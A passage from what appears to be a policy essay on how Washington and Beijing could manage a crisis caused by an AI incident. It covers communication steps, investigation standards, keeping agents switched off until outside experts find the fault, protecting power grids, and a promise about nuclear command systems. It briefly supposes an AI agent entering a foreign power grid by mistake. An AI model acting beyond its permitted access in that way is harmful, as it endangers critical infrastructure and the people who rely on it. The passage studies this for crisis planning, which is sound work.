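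5. The foreign minister and the secretary of state speak before the day is over. The presidents wait until their governments have a position.

The first three steps would have helped in the invented case, and Beijing could follow them without giving up its right to demand an apology. The fourth is the weakest, at least in Washington, where a leak could force officials to speak within hours. A real attacker could follow the whole sequence to gain a day. Both governments would therefore keep defending their networks while they talked, and each would have to accept that the other was doing the same.

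The Green-Land exercise suggests that some work has to be done before a crisis. The participants wanted standards for investigating an accident and an assurance that the owner would not use the system again until it had fixed the fault. For an AI agent, the company could publish its testing rules beforehand and keep the agent switched off until outside experts had found the cause. But neither government would let the other lead the investigation, and Beijing might not accept experts whom an American company had chosen.

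Xiao suggests identifying categories of critical infrastructure that both countries would protect. Fred Teng, who advises a foundation on US–China relations, wants the two governments to share information about threats to hospitals and power grids (Zhu 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). If both sides had promised to keep AI agents out of power grids, an American claim that an agent had entered one by mistake would be somewhat easier to believe. But military planners on both sides value access to the other's grid and would be reluctant to give it up. Neither government could easily check whether the other had kept its promise, either.

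None of these steps would do much about a demand to halt. The two governments could start by running an exercise on such a demand, using national teams so that the players had something to lose. They could also write down how they think advanced AI systems might fail. Chris Meserole, who helped found the Brookings talks, said that early memos of this kind weakened the argument that caution was pointless because the other side did not understand the dangers. Although such memos would reassure a government that its rival was careful, it could still worry that its rival was ahead.

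A promise not to use AI against the other's nuclear command systems would address the fear most likely to turn the second case into a military crisis. It would extend the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, and neither side would have to stop its research. But neither government could verify the promise, and the side that thought it was falling behind would have the most reason to doubt it.
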